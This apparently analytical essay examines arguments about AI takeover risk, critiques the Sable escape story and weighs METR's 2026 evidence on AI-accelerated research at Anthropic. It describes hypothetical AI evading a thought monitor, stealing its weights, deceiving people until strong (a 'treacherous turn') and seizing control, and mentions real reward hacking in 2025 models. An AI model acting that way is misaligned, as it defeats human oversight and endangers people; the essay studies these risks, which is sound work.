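The superforecasters' answers suggest that a general attitude to AI, which would lead people to accept or reject R, M and F together, doesn't explain most of the disagreement. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and more optimistic about the last three. For example, they thought it more likely than he did that aligned systems would be hard to build, but gave humanity a much better chance of preventing a disaster. Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would be possible by 2070, but gave premise 3 a probability of only one in a thousand.

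To find the sources of such disagreements, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI risk and people who were sceptical of it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes which questions would do most to change each group's mind. The questions for the worried group were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while those for the sceptics were mostly about the development of lethal technologies and whether AI systems had been observed seeking power in harmful ways. In many cases, settling a question that mattered to one group would not have persuaded the other.

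Progress in many widely discussed AI capabilities did not seem to matter much to either group. This is some evidence that accepting R would not bring the groups together, but it is indirect, because faster progress on particular tasks is very different from AI systems improving themselves over weeks or months. The groups also disagreed less about the risk over longer periods, so part of their dispute was about when a catastrophe might happen.

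When people's beliefs do cluster, the reason may be social. Carlsmith writes that the people he talks to most about these questions are "heavily selected" for concern about them, and he expects this to distort his thinking in ways that are hard to correct. Two friends who both give high probabilities to R and M may have found a real link between them or learned both beliefs from the same people.

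## What do critics say of scenarios in which one assumption makes the others plausible?

People can also pick up several assumptions at once from a story. The best-known recent example, in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is about Sable, an AI that escapes from its developer and eventually kills everyone. An invention at the start of the story makes much of what follows easier to believe. Critics object that readers who don't question the first assumption may accept the rest too.

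### The Sable story

A company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable with a new technique, "parallel scaling", which makes it think better when it uses more chips at once. Galvanic runs Sable on all its chips for sixteen hours to test whether it can solve some famous mathematical problems. The company has forbidden Sable to improve itself, and a smaller AI system monitors its thoughts. During the night, Sable's thinking changes into a form that the monitor can't follow, and Sable concludes that it would do better without the restrictions.

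Sable then passes its new aims on to the weaker model that Galvanic trains for the public. Copies of that model contact one another, steal Sable's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and use stolen cryptocurrency to rent computers where Sable can run unwatched. Sable acquires money, human helpers and laboratories, sabotages rival companies, and releases a virus that gives people cancer. To find treatments, people give Sable more and more computing power and let AI run more of the economy. Sable puts off improving itself until it knows how to build a successor that shares its goals, and by then people have lost control.

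| Event | Does it depend on parallel scaling? | Assumption it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Sable becomes far more capable overnight | Yes, because extra chips make it smarter at once | Discontinuous progress |
| Its monitor can't follow its thoughts | Partly. The huge run changes how it thinks, but it already reasoned in something other than words | F1 |
| Its aims pass into the public model | Partly. Sable needs its new abilities, and Galvanic has to train on what the run produced | M and F1 |
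| Copies escape and run Sable elsewhere | Partly. Other models could escape too, but this one gets smarter with every chip it rents | F2 |
| People give it computing power during the epidemic | Not for the epidemic, but the extra chips help Sable more than they would help an ordinary model | F2 |
| It becomes superintelligent | Partly. It first needs enough chips to work out how to align its successor | R |

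The story begins with discontinuous progress. Rapid self-improvement comes only at the end, after monitoring and shutdown have failed, so it can't explain why they failed.

### Is parallel scaling an extra assumption?

The blogger Scott Alexander would recommend the book to newcomers, but he thinks the story goes wrong at the start by assuming parallel scaling, which he finds possible but unjustified. He says the rest of the plot follows from this assumption, which lets a single system go from safe to dangerous in one night. Without it, he would expect many competing AI systems to improve gradually over years. Yudkowsky and Soares also differ from more moderate researchers over whether such a jump will happen. Alexander says they should have spent more time defending parallel scaling if they think it is likely, and that otherwise he can see no reason to include it except to tilt the story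 in their favour.

He prefers *AI 2027*, a scenario he worked on with Kokotajlo and other forecasters, in which a company's AI gradually becomes misaligned during development. The company releases it for the usual commercial reasons, and people hand it control of the economy because it is profitable to do so. The scenario has two endings. After the company finds evidence that its leading system is misaligned, it either slows down or carries on, and humans die if it carries on.

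*AI 2027* gives rapid self-improvement a larger role than the Sable story does. Its AI systems take over the research that produces their successors, and they become superhuman well before anyone loses control. Alexander's complaint is therefore about the sudden jump, and someone who shares it could still give R a high probability. People can also look for signs of R, such as the share of research that AI does at real companies, whereas they can't measure progress towards an invention that exists only in a story.

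Harms (2025), a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that they based the overnight run on OpenAI's o3, which had just made a large advance on a test of abstract puzzles, and that the field regularly advances in steps of this size. He adds that their argument doesn't need the new scaling technique. One commenter on his essay counts three advances behind Sable and says someone could describe the differences between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in much the same way. The story is less probable if it needs all three advances than if it needs only one. But if any of several advances could produce a jump, some jump is more probable than this particular one.

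A video retelling of the story leaves out the inventions. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the video* describes this version of Sable as closer to a scaled-up current model. It reasons in words and runs as many separate copies rather than one unified mind. AI in Context concludes that a risky scenario may not need major breakthroughs. That seems right, but the change makes the failure to notice (F1) harder to explain, because developers can read reasoning in words, at least as long as models write it down honestly. The monitoring would have to fail for some other reason, such as careless staff or a model that knows when someone is reading.

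### Does the argument need a fast takeoff?

In *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier objects to the argument behind the story that Alexander criticizes. She uses "fast takeoff" to mean a rapid, sharp jump from subhuman to superhuman ability at most intellectual tasks. She argues that two of the book's main claims depend on such a jump, namely that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone and that people will get only one chance to align it. If progress is continuous, even if it is relatively fast, she expects people to get more than one chance. Yet the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never defends the idea. Collier adds that AI has improved along fairly predictable trends. Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, but by 2025 it had already spent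 years there.

Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. In his reply to Collier, he lists the book's central claims: superintelligence is possible, nobody knows how to give it the intended goals, training it to be nice won't give it those goals, and almost any goals would give it reason to seek power. None of these claims depends on how fast AI improves. He says that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about an AI that can hardly improve itself to show that their case doesn't require an intelligence explosion. He also objects that Collier treats continuous progress as if it were gradual. *AI 2027* extends existing trends and still arrives at an intelligence explosion.

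Harms is right that continuous progress can be very fast, and that Sable barely improves itself before people lose control. But the claims he lists mostly concern misaligned goals (M). They don't show that developers would fail to notice a problem or to stop the system (F), which is where Collier thinks the pace of progress matters.

In the comments on his essay, Collier accepted that she had been careless in saying that everything depends on an intelligence explosion. Her narrower claim is that the book needs a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous system and the ones before it. She finds the book's case plausible without one and would agree that the chance of catastrophe is unacceptably high, but she can't find an argument that catastrophe is certain. One of the book's defenders agreed that the book doesn't prove this.

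A strong argument that a discontinuity in AI progress would lead to catastrophe can support serious worry, but near-certainty requires an almost equally strong argument that catastrophe would happen without one. Suppose a discontinuity has a probability of 50%, and superintelligence would lead to catastrophe 99% of the time with a discontinuity and 40% of the time without one. The overall probability of catastrophe is then about 70%. To raise it to 95% without making a discontinuity more likely, a pessimist would have to show that catastrophe is at least 91% likely when progress is continuous.

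### Do lessons from weaker systems carry over?

Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid discovered too late for a second attempt at deflecting it. People already have spacecraft and much of the relevant knowledge, but they get only one chance because failure would kill everyone. Similarly, smooth progress does not give people a second chance at the first AI system able to take over, but it can let them practice on weaker systems, which Harms agrees would help. He and Collier disagree about how much of what developers learn from those systems will still be true of one that could take over.

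Suppose a future system would have 100 serious flaws if developers built it today. Some of these flaws also appear in weaker systems, and with each new generation developers find and fix half of those that remain. The other flaws appear only in the final system.

| Flaws that weaker systems also have | Flaws left after 2 generations | Flaws left after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 0.1 |
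| 95 | 29 | 5.1 |
| 80 | 40 | 20.1 |

Ten generations of practice remove nearly all the flaws in the top row but leave 20 in the bottom row, and a hundred more generations would not remove those 20. A sudden jump would make the case in the bottom row more likely, because the final system would have less in common with the ones that developers had studied. Rapid but smooth self-improvement would not necessarily have this effect, though it might leave developers too little time to fix half the visible flaws in each generation.

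Critics ask why a flaw would stay hidden until the end if progress is smooth. Barak says the book implicitly assumes a sharp threshold between superintelligent AI and everything below it. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes him and answers that the threshold is the point at which a takeover first becomes possible. This is the King Lear problem, and smooth progress does not remove it. A MIRI staff member gives the example of a general who receives one new soldier a day. His army grows smoothly, but at some point it becomes large enough for a coup. In Carlsmith's framework, too, a system's best choice can switch suddenly from cooperation to takeover.

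This reply is good because it explains how F1 could be likely even without discontinuous progress. But it requires nearly every earlier misaligned system to wait for the right moment. With thousands of systems, some would probably overestimate their chances and try too soon. Collier also doubts that there is one level of intelligence at which an AI can take over the world. Whether an AI could succeed also depends on how people respond and whether they have AI systems of their own. She expects a wide range of intelligence levels at which AI outperforms human experts but could not defeat humanity by itself, partly because biological research needs slow experiments as well as intelligence. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, likewise finds no clear reason in the book to expect a sharp divide between systems that are safe to study and the first one that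 could kill everyone.

Developers may also learn about a flaw without fixing it. Collier says developers have solved most of the bad behaviour they have seen so far, or could with a little work. A commenter replied by citing reward hacking in three models from 2025, including o3. The companies knew about the problem before release and could not fix it in time. Lessons from weaker systems may therefore carry over and still go unused, because a company would rather release a flawed model than wait.

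### What discontinuity did for Bostrom's argument

Collier and Harms are continuing an older dispute about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, argues that Bostrom's conclusion, that an existential catastrophe is likely, depends on a discontinuous jump in capability. The jump supports three other claims:

- A single AI system could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to defeat everyone else.
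- People could not solve the alignment problem by trial and error.
- A "treacherous turn" is likely, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong.

The first claim makes shutdown more likely to fail (F2), the second makes misaligned goals more likely to last (M), and the third makes monitoring more likely to fail (F1). Without the jump, each claim needs new support. Rivals might be nearly as capable as the leading system, developers could learn from small mistakes, and less able systems would try to deceive people and get caught.

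Martin (2020), in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, shows that some of this support survives if progress is fast but smooth. In a scenario he quotes, the leading AI project is only six months ahead of the next, but progress is so fast that six months are worth 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. R could therefore give one project a decisive advantage without any jump, which supports the first of Bostrom's claims. The second claim, about trial and error, depends much more on a jump, because Martin expects that weaker systems could still supervise stronger ones if progress were fast, but probably not if there were a large jump.

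Martin also considers what makes some technologies advance suddenly. Guns improved through many small inventions and were at first worse than crossbows in some ways. Heavier-than-air flight arrived suddenly, partly because few people were working on it. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly because a chain reaction doesn't happen until every part is in place. Too many people work on AI for it to resemble early flight, so a sudden advance would require intelligence to have a threshold like that of a chain reaction. Martin finds no clear reason to expect one but doesn't rule it out. But a technique like parallel scaling could cause a sudden advance without such a threshold if developers discovered it when they already owned a great many chips.

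In 2020, the researcher Ben Garfinkel raised broader doubts about the classic arguments. He doesn't reject Bostrom's theses about instrumental convergence and orthogonality, but he says they come nowhere near establishing a high level of risk, although many writers treated them as if they almost did. He still finds some merit in the basic intuition that people could not stop AI systems that were more powerful than they are and had different goals, and that small but important differences in goals may be hard to rule out. He does not consider a discontinuity part of that intuition, and he is unsure whether anyone can turn it into a rigorous argument.

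### Are the arguments circular?

One critic of *Superintelligence* says that Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff assume what they are meant to prove. For example, Bostrom suggests that the range of human intelligence may be narrow compared with what is possible, so AI might cross it quickly. The critic replies that a short distance takes little time only if progress is already fast. Bostrom also suggests that an AI might become much more capable once it had read a large store of human knowledge. The critic answers that reading speed matters little if people need years to design a system that can learn so much by reading.

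The charge is fair for the first example. The second is incomplete but not circular, since it correctly describes what would follow if someone built such a system. A third argument of Bostrom's concerns a "hardware overhang", in which developers have far more computing power than their AI can use until a software change lets it use all of it. Parallel scaling is a new version of this idea. The critic replies that developers of a promising system would already be using all the hardware they could get. This is an objection to how likely an overhang is and doesn't show that the argument is circular.

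Reasoning from links between assumptions can also be circular in a different way, because the links run in both directions. If R makes F more probable, then F makes R more probable. The forecaster in the first worked example gave R a probability of 20%, and F a probability of 70% if R is true and 22% overall. The probability that both are true is therefore 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. She gets the same result if she starts from F, since R has a probability of 64% if F is true, and 0.22 × 0.64 is also 14%.

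Using both links at once would be a mistake. Someone might argue that R is 64% likely because developers will fail to stop it, and that F is 70% likely because improvement will be so rapid. Multiplying these figures gives 45%, more than three times the right answer, though the argument adds no independent evidence for either assumption. An argument in which one assumption supports the rest is sound only if there is separate evidence for that assumption.

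### Routes without rapid self-improvement

Defenders can reply that AI could take over even without the first assumption. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), for example, describes a gradual loss of human influence. Adamczewski notes that Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace stopped assuming a discontinuity but remained concerned about alignment. One objection is that people would fix the misalignment early on. A common answer is that early systems might be hard to fix but aligned well enough to be useful, so companies would keep using them.

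Soares argued in 2022 that the case for disaster is disjunctive, since survival requires many separate things to go right. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about the story in their book, saying they could have written about thousands of superhuman AI systems waiting for the right moment, and that the many possible futures "all lead to the same place". These routes are not fully separate, because most of them need the strong form of M. Evidence that developers can reliably give AI the goals they intend would therefore count against nearly all of them at once.

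The more convincing these other routes are, the less it matters whether R makes M and F more probable. The pessimistic reading of the 2026 incidents already weakened the link in this way. The table compares the forecaster's original figures with those of a more extreme pessimist, who gives both M and F a probability of 95%, whatever the speed of progress.

| View | M and F if R is false | M and F if R is true | M and F overall |
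|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Speed makes no difference | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

On the forecaster's figures, M and F are 14 times as likely to be true together if R is true, whereas on the pessimist's figures R makes no difference. Such a pessimist can't use those figures to argue that accepting R should make sceptics much more worried. Disproving R would also barely weaken that pessimist's case. Harms's defence protects the book from doubts about R, but it also means that M and F must each be convincing without R.

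The choice also affects policy because, as Collier says, different takeover stories call for different responses. If rapid self-improvement is the main reason to expect monitoring and shutdown to fail, slowing AI research down could remove much of the danger. If they would probably fail however fast AI improves, a slowdown helps only if people use the time to learn how to align AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and to monitor anyone who owns more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024. Collier thinks this proposal depends on beliefs that their book barely defends, including that one superintelligent AI will emerge and that no other system could keep it in check. Harms denies that their argument assumes a single AI.

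### Why a detailed story can mislead

Each detail that an author adds to a story makes the story less probable, or at best leaves its probability unchanged, but it can make the story feel more probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this error in 1983 and called it the conjunction fallacy. In their most famous example, they told people about Linda, a woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller because the longer description sounded more like her, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

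Adding a cause to a scenario can make it seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the following year. They asked others about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although the first question covered floods from any cause, including earthquakes.

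The error is tempting because earthquakes do make floods more likely. Suppose a large earthquake has a probability of 1%, and a deadly flood has a probability of 20% if the earthquake happens and 0.5% if it doesn't. The earthquake makes the flood 40 times as likely, but the probability of both happening is 0.2%, while the probability of a flood from any cause is about 0.7%. In the same way, parallel scaling may make it much easier to believe that Sable escapes, but a takeover that begins with parallel scaling can't be more probable than a takeover of any kind.

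Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this danger in the book's online *Resources for Part II*, where they write that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and that readers should not fixate on one narrative when each of its choices may seem plausible in isolation. They tell a story because it can help people think concretely about how the future might go. A story can also give readers a good reason to think an outcome more likely, by showing them a route to it that they had overlooked. For example, someone who had never considered that earthquakes cause floods should think floods a little more likely after hearing a story in which one does.

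A story shows a link between two assumptions only if it explains how the first makes the second more likely, and the explanation should still work when incidental details change. Readers can test this by removing the first assumption. If the research in *AI 2027* went ten times more slowly, the company would have far longer to act on its evidence of misalignment before its AI became superhuman. R therefore makes F2 more likely but not certain, because the two endings show that people could still decide to slow down.

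The same test gives a mixed result for Sable. Without the overnight jump, Galvanic might have noticed its monitor gradually losing track of Sable's thoughts, so the story shows a link between discontinuous progress and F1. But Kraus also finds other steps unrealistic. Galvanic does no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt the model just as uncritically, and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's cyberattacks, and nobody suspects an AI during years of plague.

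In 2026, companies missed serious breaches by their own models for weeks, which makes some of this easier to believe, but investigators eventually traced the breaches to AI, which makes other parts less plausible. Most of the steps on Kraus's list have little to do with parallel scaling, so a reader who accepts that invention still has to decide how likely each of them is.

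## How likely is rapid self-improvement on present evidence?

The full scenario can't be more probable than rapid self-improvement (R), so it matters a great deal how likely R is. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the work. This is a real acceleration but does not amount to R.

R would make monitoring and shutdown fail only if AI improved quickly compared with the time people need to notice a problem and respond. A twofold speed-up is much smaller than the one in the monitoring examples. It would shorten a capability doubling time of 16 weeks to eight, so developers who took eight weeks to respond would face a system twice as capable as the one they had investigated. If capability doubled every two weeks, the system would be 16 times as capable.

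A company can also use a great deal of AI in its research without getting close to R. *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues) reports on an expert workshop held in July 2025. Some observers see the growing use of AI in AI research as a step towards full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Both views are compatible with research going twice as fast, but they differ on whether the pace will keep rising.

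### When would the feedback loop sustain itself?

Diminishing returns and a shortage of chips can both slow the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Researchers who model this process, such as Tom Davidson, start from a formula that the economist Charles Jones developed for research in general. One version is:

speed of progress = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

A is the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of each chip. E is the amount of research effort, and k is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if, for example, additional researchers have to wait for the same chips. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

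While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, E grows in proportion to A. Each doubling of A then multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ because there is more effort, and divides it by 2^β because the next improvement is harder. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller.

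The table shows what happens with invented values if the first doubling takes a year.

| λ | β | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 12 months | 5.2 months | 1.8 months |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 12 months | 15.8 months | 22.4 months |

The rows differ only in how much a shortage of chips limits the value of extra researchers, and this difference alone determines whether the loop speeds up or fades.

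A self-sustaining loop does not guarantee R. In the top row, ten doublings take more than four and a half years, and people would have most of that time to adapt. R is also possible without a self-sustaining loop. Suppose the values in the bottom row are correct, but automation suddenly gives a company so many AI researchers that progress becomes ten times as fast. The first doubling then takes 1.2 months, and five doublings take about seven months instead of at least five years, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. With λ at 0.6, the tenfold speedup would take about 46 times as much research effort as before, which is a lot but not absurd for software that a company can copy.

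The probability of R therefore depends on both the size of the initial speed-up and whether it leads to further speed-ups. The speed-up can begin before AI takes over every task. In a May review of Anthropic's risk assessment, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that research accelerates substantially before it is fully automated.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

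In its *Independent Assessment*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this estimate very uncertain and says the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

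The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from other companies, the estimate falls to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

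The choice of index also matters. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's index most closely because coding skills matter more for starting a feedback loop. But that index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and METR warns that it may exaggerate real improvement. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

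### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

Progress can accelerate without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Acceleration from a new kind of model does not show that AI had begun to do the research. METR's comparison period already includes the first reasoning models, so their arrival alone is unlikely to explain a further doubling.

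METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the doubling either. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. The 80% figure is a judgement by people who had seen the internal data, not a direct measurement.

Other signs suggest a much larger contribution from AI. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In informal polls in October, employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little thought into them.

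Even if the employees were right, the company's research might not go 12 times as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research overall would go about twice as fast. The remaining 45% might consist of waiting for training runs or deciding which ideas to try. Further gains would depend on whether AI could speed up that part too, because speeding up the first 55% more would achieve little.

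METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its researchers changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and have no confidence in this conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. That analysis would have helped most in judging whether λ is greater than β.

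METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster too. METR takes no payment from Anthropic but relies on it for access, which is a reason for some caution about a report whose evidence few people can see.

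### Has Anthropic passed its own warning level?

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. METR's interviews suggest a smaller role for autonomous research, since staff said that progress comes mainly from people working with AI's help. However, METR sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

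A rise from 1% to 26% in six months doesn't mean that research became 26 times as fast, because the AI may have taken over tasks that weren't slowing down the rest. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a confidential version was less definite. The central estimate in that version was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the company's leading indicators.

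The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful, but it matters if a company has promised to act when it crosses a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the later study and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

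The company and its evaluators looked at much of the same internal data but still disagreed on whether research had reached the warning level.

The measurements may also become less useful as AI improves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that, based on METR's tests of public models, the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

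### Why real research may be slower than the benchmarks suggest

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have relied too much on benchmarks. The best-known chart, from METR, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long they would take a person. Influential forecasts extend this trend until AI can do tasks that would take people years. Naam compares these forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that AI succeeds only on much shorter tasks.

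The difference is also growing. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate rose much more slowly than the original *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would imply. Naam attributes the difference to how benchmarks are built. They need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real research contains many tasks that are harder to mark.

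This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that depend on task length, but it doesn't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. He also measures something different, since AI could fail at most long projects and still double the speed of research by doing thousands of short tasks for people who plan the projects.

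His evidence is stronger against the step from a twofold speed-up to R. To get much beyond a factor of two, AI would probably have to take over the longer, messier work, such as choosing a direction and noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. OpenAI's data suggests that AI is improving at this work more slowly than the benchmarks imply.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a small public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, gives some idea of what that work involves. So far, 82 improvements have made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated, according to The Decoder, that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, and contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. AI agents had made only small contributions so far. METR started its own test of six AI models from a record set in March 2026, so the result may not hold for the systems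 Anthropic was using by October. But the contest shows why forecasters pay so much attention to "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying, since an AI system with poor taste can quickly waste a great deal of computing power.

### What do the forecasts for 2027 predict?

METR's study led the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, to change its forecasts sharply. Less than three months earlier, in August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had said that the group's forecasts had become only slightly shorter. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November, and it is five months ahead of the schedule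 in *AI 2027*.

They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

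Lifland and colleagues reach the first of these conclusions by several methods:

- If research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, the superhuman researcher arrives between July and September 2027.
- If the productivity gains that employees report keep growing exponentially, it arrives in mid-2028.
- If the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation keeps changing as it has, it arrives in late 2027.
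- If their full model has to match METR's estimate of the current speed-up, the median date is February 2027. The date is later if the model also has to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on recent data from Anthropic, and a mistake in that data could move several of the dates together. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say there may be errors in the modelling, though they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

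A simple model by Davidson predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements are enough to sustain the feedback loop. This condition is close to assuming rapid self-improvement, so the result can't be used as evidence for it.

Christiano reached a similar view by judgement. According to thezvi, he said in November that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. METR's results impressed him because the pace of research had roughly doubled, even after allowing for diminishing returns and limited computing power. He also put the risk of losing control over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. In the lectures published by Christiano and Wiblin, he says no quantitative model supports such numbers and any figure is a subjective opinion.

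If people could lose control within the year only after superintelligence arrived, his two estimates together would imply that the overall risk of more than 10% rises to more than 30% in cases where superintelligence does arrive. His concern about the coming year therefore seems to come mostly from the effect he expects very rapid progress to have on human control.

Other observers who take the evidence seriously are more cautious. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He thinks some people are treating a possibility as the most likely outcome, and warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration can shift the date a lot. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even most people who worry about such risks expect the extreme dangers to be a few years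 away, not a few months. Cotra described evidence that "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but also called for far more and better evidence.

| Forecaster | Event | Estimate | Relation to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Likely | An ability that could start R |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Somewhat below 50% | An ability that could start R |
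| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | 35–65% | Very capable AI, however it arises |
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year | About 1 in 3 | Very capable AI, which he expects mainly through automated research |

None of these figures is a probability of R. A company might build a superhuman AI researcher and find that chip shortages keep progress to three times its old speed, and AI could become able to do all white-collar work through ordinary progress. The forecasts are still relevant to R, because if the superhuman researcher arrives during 2027 and AI can automate all white-collar work by the end of that year, the step between them takes months. Kokotajlo says that an intelligence explosion looks likely in 2027, but he gives no separate probability for the loop becoming strong enough.

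A forecast that assumes nobody slows research also needs adjusting before it can go into the chain rule. Suppose a forecaster gives R a 45% chance without a slowdown, and sees a one-in-three chance that companies or governments will slow research enough to prevent R. Her overall probability for R should be two-thirds of 45%, or 30%.

### How far should the new evidence move a forecast?

If R arrives gradually, research must become twice as fast before it becomes ten times as fast, so we would expect to see a result like METR's along the way. But we would also expect it if AI were going to make research only three times as fast before a shortage of chips or good ideas limited further gains. How much the result supports R depends on how much more likely it is in the first case than in the second.

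The forecaster in the first worked example gave R a probability of 20%. The table shows how much she should update, keeping her other figures the same, depending on how much more likely she thinks METR's result would be if R is true than if it is false. The last two columns show the same for a sceptic who started at 1% but shares her views on M and F.

| How many times likelier the result is if R is true | Her new R | Her full scenario | Sceptic's new R | Sceptic's full scenario |
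|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 20% | 8.4% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 11% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 43% | 18% | 2.9% | 1.2% |

The middle row seems the more reasonable reading of a single doubling at one company on tasks that are easy to mark. A second doubling within the next year would be much stronger evidence, because most of the bottlenecks sceptics expect should have started to slow progress by then. If the pace levelled off near two while AI took over more and more of the research, that would count strongly against R.

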